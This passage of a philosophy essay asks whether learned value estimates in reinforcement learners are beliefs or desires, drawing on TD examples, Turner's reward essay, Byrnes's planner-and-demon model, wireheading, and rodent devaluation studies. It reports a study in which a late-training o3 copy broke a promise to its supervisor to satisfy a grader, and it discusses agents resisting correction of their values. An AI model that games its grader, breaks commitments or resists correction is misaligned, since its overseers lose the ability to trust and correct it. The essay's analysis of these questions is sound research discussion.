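De Font-Reaulx gives an example in which the condition fails because the target is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. Suppose a salad is worth 1 and produces a signal of 0.2, while a doughnut is worth −1 and produces a signal of 2. The agent's estimates will settle at 0.2 and 2. The TD errors will then be zero, so eating more doughnuts will not correct the estimates. Overoptimisation of a reward model has the same structure, with the proxy's score in place of the sugar signal.

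People can sometimes do better than this, because they have other sources of evidence. In another of de Font-Reaulx's examples, someone wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less without taking a bite. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, an essay with a similar theory, describes someone who enjoys escamoles, a Mexican dish, and then learns that it is made of ant larvae. Her disgust lowers her opinion of the dish. On reflection, she decides that the disgust comes from an automatic aversion to insects and tells her little about what she values, so she partly restores her opinion. A plain TD learner can't discount a signal like this, because it has no model of what produced the signal.

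This theory is consistent with the claim that something outside the estimate sets the standard, since basic value never changes, but it makes value estimates look more like besires. De Font-Reaulx holds that every motivational state aims to track expected basic value, and that nothing is simply an end or simply a means. Nora's estimate of tea would both represent how valuable tea is and move her to make some.

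But it is hard to say why the target in the sugar example is health. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and nothing in the world has to correspond to it. Someone could spend his life pursuing holiness even if there were no such thing. In a plain TD learner, the only quantity that regulates motivation is the estimate itself, which follows sugar, and nothing in the learner represents health. If the signal was *meant* to indicate health, that is a fact about whoever designed the learner.

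### Whose end is it?

According to the *reward hypothesis*, everything we mean by a goal can be described as maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that this is true exactly when preferences over possible histories satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth. Under the fifth, putting the same event before two possible futures may weaken the preference between them, but only by a factor that depends only on that event.

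The theorem applies whether the preferences belong to the agent or to a designer who sends the agent a signal. Bowling and colleagues note that the second case is common in practice. A system can therefore learn from a good reward function without having the goal that the function expresses.

This is a problem for the third step of the argument. A derived desire, like Nora's for the kettle to boil, depends on another desire of the same person. A guide dog stops at kerbs because its trainers rewarded it for stopping, which they did to protect blind people from traffic. The dog's urge to stop isn't derived from any concern of its own about traffic. Similarly, a chatbot's tendencies would be derived only if the chatbot itself wanted reward, or something else that those tendencies serve.

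In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that trained systems generally won't want reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the press, such as recognising trash and reaching for it, which are about trash rather than the button. If the robot later works out what the button does, it will know that pressing the button would make it more likely to do so again, but it has no reason to care about that.

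Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. He argues that training need not produce such agents just because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people don't organise their lives around it. If a robot is rewarded for reaching a goal that is also the only red object in the room, training selects just as strongly for going to red objects. Something similar happened in CoinRun, where the character learned to run right and ignored the coin that had earned it the reward.

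Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the highest reward, but they require it to keep trying everything, and real systems explore much less than that. Turner remarks that a person who met this requirement would eventually have to travel across the world to take cocaine if that were rewarding enough.

The essay drew much disagreement. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target of a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Q-learning seems to be one of them, because the system takes whichever action has the highest predicted return. In 2023 Turner added a note saying the essay applies only to methods that adjust a policy directly, such as PPO. Some of the dispute may also be about wording. A commenter suggested that reward could be the target of the training process but not of the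 system it produces.

A more serious objection concerns cases where training rewards something other than the intended task. *Physics of RL* (2026) observes that seeking reward always does well in reinforcement learning. If a person rewards an agent for cleaning floors by pressing a button, an agent that wants clean floors loses reward whenever that person makes a mistake, while one that wants the button pressed doesn't. But many other aims may do equally well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) points out that a desire for reward, a collection of habits or an almost arbitrary long-term goal could each produce behaviour that training favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make several closely related motivations plausible.

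### Models that care about the grader

Turner noted that the analysis did not cover systems that start out as language models. That exception has become important because language models are trained on text about reward before they receive any. They can therefore produce thoughts about reward early in reward-based training, which can then strengthen those thoughts like any others.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether this happens. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They then trained some copies further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the automatic grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained other copies on documents in which the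 two were swapped. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

The researchers had to describe both parties' wishes in each story. When they described only one party's wishes in a preliminary experiment, the models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model that wrote code in the grader's favourite style might then have been trying to please its users rather than the grader.

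In one test, the model had promised its supervisor something and could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy followed the grader in either direction, against the supposed wishes of the company that made it. On questions of coding style, sensitivity to the grader also rose during training, while the balance between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also measured gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and a version of it that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the modified one.

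This is much what a Humean would predict. When the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader, its behaviour changed as if it had a standing desire to satisfy the grader. The belief doesn't look like a besire, because the same documents changed the early copy's behaviour far less. Something else in the late copy apparently made the belief affect its behaviour more, though the early copy may also have absorbed the documents less well.

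The experiment counts against any general claim that trained models don't care about what gets rewarded. It doesn't show that the late copy was a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, since the copy broke its promise in order to finish the task. It also doesn't show that satisfying the grader was an end in itself. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Either way, the end now belongs to the system as well as to its trainers, and the third step of the argument applies better to the late copy than to the guide dog.

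### Desires inside a reward-maximising whole

A goal can also belong to one part of a system. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes imagines a planner that understands the world and has desires about it, and a "little demon" that edits those desires. The demon understands nothing and only compares how much the planner wants what is happening with how much reward arrives. If the planner gives a situation 10 points of desire and the reward is −5, the demon lowers the desire, perhaps by marking down whatever the planner is thinking about.

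The demon stands for the learning rule, and the planner's desires stand for the learned value function. Byrnes says that the planner and demon together make up a reward-maximising agent, but that the planner is usually trying to get something other than reward, such as food, friendship or a charged battery. The planner may even want to stop the demon from changing its desires. People don't usually mind if their taste in ice cream changes, but they would object if their brains were gradually making them stop loving their children.

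A Humean can fairly complain that Byrnes uses "desire" for anything that makes an agent do one thing instead of another, which makes it easy for a value estimate to count as one. But the example does show how an estimate can be fitted to reward and then guide action without relying on a desire for reward. When the planner decides to charge its battery, it consults how much it wants a charged battery and doesn't consider reward. People also object to losing their love for their children in a way that they don't object to losing a false belief about means. An agent that resisted correction of its value estimates would therefore be treating them as more than beliefs about means. The TD learners described so far don't resist correction, because they have no view about whether they should go on learning.

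### Taking the reward away

A derived desire should disappear when the end it serves does. We can test this in the corridor by setting the reward for leaving C to 0 after the system has learned the values 0.81, 0.9 and 1. As before, γ is 0.9 and each update closes half the gap.

| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After pass 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| After pass 2 | 0.81 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
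| After pass 3 | 0.709 | 0.45 | 0.125 |

On the first pass, the system moves from A to B and finds B as valuable as it predicted, so V(A) stays the same. The outcome is worse than predicted only at C. If the system could choose at the start between entering A and doing something else worth 0.5, it would walk the corridor five times without reward before it switched to the alternative. A planner with a model of the corridor would need to learn only once that C no longer gives a reward, and could then work out that all three rooms are worth 0.

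The estimate for A can still be derived from reward even though it goes on favouring the corridor when there is no reward left. Similarly, someone who hasn't heard that the tea shop has closed will keep walking toward it, and her desire to get there is still derived. The TD learner updates slowly, but the estimate falls as it does. If the weights are frozen, the estimate stays where it is, which looks more like independence, but then prediction errors can no longer correct it.

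A deeper flaw in the test is that it changes two things at once. Setting the reward to 0 removes the end and also makes the estimates false. A besire, a single state that is both a belief and a desire, should disappear in that case too. If a decisive argument convinces someone that adultery isn't wrong, her belief that it is wrong and her motive to avoid it may disappear together, but this wouldn't show that the motive came from a separate desire. A better test would remove the supposed desire and leave the prediction true.

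### Mice that keep pressing and rats that need salt

Experiments on *outcome devaluation* come closer to this. An animal learns to press a lever for food, and researchers then make it stop wanting the food, though it still has good reason to expect food from the lever. They test it without giving any food, so that it can't learn from receiving food it no longer wants. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with the classic finding that animals press less if their training was moderate but keep pressing as before if it was extensive.

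Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found the same pattern in 27 mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. One group had two days on the final training schedule and the other had seven. Before each test, a mouse could drink as much as it liked of either the flavour the lever had delivered in training or the other one. The two-day group pressed less after drinking the lever's flavour than after drinking the other. In the overtrained seven-day group, the flavour made no significant difference.

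The researchers then reversed the arrangement, so that the drink came every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed the lever, which restarted the clock. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and so got fewer drinks. But when the researchers inhibited the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, overtrained mice became sensitive to the value of the drink again.

Mice with less training fit the Humean picture well, because they have an expectation about the lever and a separate appetite for the drink. Overtrained mice press whether or not they want the drink. This apparent independence from desire isn't good evidence of a besire, because whatever keeps them pressing also responds poorly to evidence that pressing has stopped working. Inhibiting one brain region made the mice sensitive to the drink's value again, so they had probably kept that information while a habit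 overrode it.

This condition may be harder to produce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failed attempts to make people insensitive to devaluation by training them for longer. In one experiment, people cut their responses by an average of 74 percent when the outcome no longer mattered and by 2 percent when it still did, and longer training made no significant difference.

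Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, changed a desire in the other direction. Rats learned that when a metal lever appeared, a solution as salty as the Dead Sea would flow into their mouths. They hated it and learned to turn away from the lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave them injections that made their bodies crave salt, a condition the rats had never been in.

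The next day the lever appeared without the salt solution. The rats went straight to it the first time they saw it, and sniffed and nibbled it, although the solution had always tasted disgusting to them. Their behaviour toward a lever that predicted sugar hardly changed, and they still ignored a lever that predicted nothing. When their salt levels returned to normal, the lever that had predicted salt attracted them much less, again without their having tasted the solution in the meantime.

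Robinson and Berridge argue that this contradicts TD models, in which a cue has a stored value that changes only through further experience. It does contradict the simplest ones, because a single stored number for the lever would still have been negative that morning. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) shows that adding a measure of bodily need to an otherwise standard reinforcement learner can account for how salt deficiency changes an animal's response to salty tastes. Byrnes similarly suggests that in brains, learned predictors estimate things like "this will lead to eating salt", and a simpler, innate system determines how desirable salt is at the moment.

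The rats' expectation of salt presumably stayed the same while its effect on them reversed, so that effect depended on a separate bodily need. The robot with successor features likewise changed direction when someone altered the weight for meeting people. This test gives a less clear result for a value estimate that doesn't separate the expected outcome from its desirability. The nearest equivalent is to reverse the rule that picks the highest value, though a defender of besires may doubt that this is much like removing a desire.

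### Wireheading

A system is *wireheading* if it produces its own reward signal and bypasses whatever the signal was supposed to indicate. The term comes from the idea of a wire that stimulates the brain's reward system directly. Suppose the can-collecting robot finds a button that gives it a reward of 10 for each press. It might pursue the signal by pressing the button, pursue what the signal stood for by collecting cans, or do neither.

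If the robot uses Q-learning and sometimes tries actions at random, it will eventually press the button. With α at 0.5, a single press raises its estimate for pressing from 0 to at least 5. That is more than it expects from the cans it could collect in the next few minutes, so it will probably stay at the button. It doesn't need a concept of reward to do this, because it would do the same if the button dispensed ten cans. A planner that could predict its own reward signal might press the button as soon as it learned how the button was wired.

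The kind of agent de Font-Reaulx describes would leave the button alone. If it wants cans and treats reward as evidence about them, pressing the button would only give it misleading evidence, just as tampering with the bathroom scales would only give a dieter a misleading weight.

Byrnes thinks a learning planner might come to want reward a little, alongside other things, as most people seem to want pleasure, or might come to want nothing else. The outcome depends partly on the order in which it learns things. For example, a child who learns early that sweets predict a certain reward comes to want sweets. When she learns years later that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward equally well, there is no prediction error left to correct, so the learning rule doesn't make her want the signals.

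Finally, if the office stopped using cans, a robot with a trained policy and frozen weights might roll past the button and keep visiting the places where cans used to be, pursuing neither the signal nor what the signal stood for.

If the robot understands the signal and wants it, its estimates are beliefs about how to get it, as the Humean claims. If it wants cans, its estimates still serve an end, but that end isn't reward. If it only repeats what training reinforced, it may have no end of its own that could give its states their motivating force. The Humean can still point to its builders' ends, but those explain why the robot has its habits, not what moves it across the office.
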